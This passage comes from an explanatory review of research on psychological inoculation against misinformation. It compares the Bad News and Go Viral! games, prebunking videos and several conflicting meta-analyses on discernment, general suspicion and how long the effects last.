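The title of the reanalysis is more definite than its results. Given its reported statistics, the games' true effect on discernment could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 0.2 to a gain of almost 0.4. A gain at the upper end would be larger than any effect on judging trustworthiness in the first five video experiments. The reanalysis covered only games, so it provides no direct evidence about the videos.

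One later experiment, with 1,002 people in India, did find a substantial improvement of 0.45 after *Bad News*, but everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discernment did not improve, and there was no clear evidence that the game made people more suspicious in general. This experiment had only two true headlines in each set and no control group.

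Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why the game may not help. It mostly teaches people to recognise false news rather than true news. The techniques it covers may not be specific to false news, since another team found that reputable newspapers' coverage of COVID-19 was highly polarised. People may also judge news better by intuition than by rules. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants did better than chance although they said they were mostly guessing. The group prefers a different kind of training, in which people learn from many examples with feedback, so it has an interest in how the game is judged.

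Feedback may improve the games too. Leder and colleagues (2024) added exercises that told players whether their answers were right. In their largest experiment with a control group (2,558 people), players who did the exercises became slightly better at telling true from false (0.06), while those who only played did not. Suspicion rose by 0.16 with the exercises and 0.35 without them. Seabrooke and colleagues call the gain in discernment negligible, but the exercises seem to have limited the rise in suspicion.

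### The newest pooled estimates

The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall. The team included Lewandowsky and van der Linden, who had worked on the video experiments.

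*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pooled individual answers from 30 experiments, found instead that inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to call any item false but no better at telling true items from false ones.

| Analysis | Experiments | Participants | Discernment | General suspicion |
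|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | 13, on games | About 17,900 | No clear gain | Higher |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33, on games and videos | 37,025 | Better | No higher |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* | 30, on several methods | 30,530 | No better | Higher |

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford wrote that the 33 experiments made him more inclined to believe that inoculation works, but he still had doubts because they all came from one extended research group. If the group's false items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and pooling more such experiments would not reveal the problem. This may explain part of the disagreement, since the misleading posts in the video experiments were built around the technique the video had just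 taught, whereas the results of experiments with real headlines depend on how often false news uses that technique.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, favoured inoculation, and an American Psychological Association consensus statement cited it. In August 2025, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised "serious concerns" about the meta-analysis's methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. Two weeks earlier, in *Correction*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had revised their description of the methods to say that they had also included studies without full random assignment. They reported that removing one such study made little difference to the results.

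Other ways of fighting misinformation can also make people doubt true information. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These methods made people less likely to believe both false and true information. Stafford cites the study as independent evidence against inoculation, but none of the three methods was an inoculation. The researchers later corrected their declaration of interests to include funding from Meta, Facebook's parent company, which they had mentioned only in the acknowledgements.

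People are not gullible on average. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they were better at recognising false items as false than true items as true. A lesson that only makes people more suspicious would therefore add to the more common mistake, which is doubting true news.

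In the preprint, paying people for discernment was the one method that improved it without making them more suspicious. This suggests that some people can already tell sound from unsound items but don't normally make the effort.

### How long the effects last

The YouTube test measured effects within a day of watching, typically after about 18 hours. In an experiment on the games that Maertens and colleagues reported in 2021, the effect was negligible after nine weeks unless people took repeated tests in between. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that the effect lasts at most 13 weeks, with regular reminders. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, the effect that faded in the nine-week experiment was extra suspicion, since discernment had not improved in the first place.

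Other results are mixed. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, the benefit of a short lesson lasted seven days, but the benefit of a more complete five-day game had disappeared by the follow-up. In the preprint, discernment was better three to four weeks after training, but people were also more suspicious. These follow-ups are shorter than the year-long ones for the African school lessons, though a 90-second video is easier to repeat than a term of classes.

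People who remember what they learned may still not act on it. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people used lessons on emotional manipulation while looking at a feed of posts, rather than while answering questions about techniques, and found limited effects.

### Learning the names of fallacies

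None of these experiments directly tested whether learning the names of fallacies makes people dismiss sound arguments. That would require showing people sound arguments that have a feature the lesson warns against. In the video experiments, the neutral posts left the technique out, so a viewer who distrusted every emotional post would have done very well. But emotional headlines can also be accurate. One of the YouTube headlines was about a sick elderly person who got "TERRIBLE medical care only after ENORMOUS wait", and a real newspaper could print that about a real patient.

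The closest evidence comes from the game *Go Viral!*. Immediately after playing it, people rated true posts about COVID-19 as more manipulative than Tetris players did, but the difference had disappeared a week later. So a short lesson can make accurate information seem manipulative, at least briefly.

Someone who has learned only a list of fallacies could also repeat the African student's mistake of taking weak support for a claim as proof that the claim is false, because knowing the names of fallacies doesn't give them a way to check whether the claim is true.

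Some lessons also conflict with lateral reading. Someone who had watched only the *ad hominem* video might dismiss as a personal attack the fact that a lobbying firm runs a website about the minimum wage. The label "fake expert" carries the opposite risk, that people will reject a source too readily. Opponents could have applied it to Grimes, who helped write the wireless-radiation checklist, but later evidence on cancer in people came out closer to his view than to theirs.
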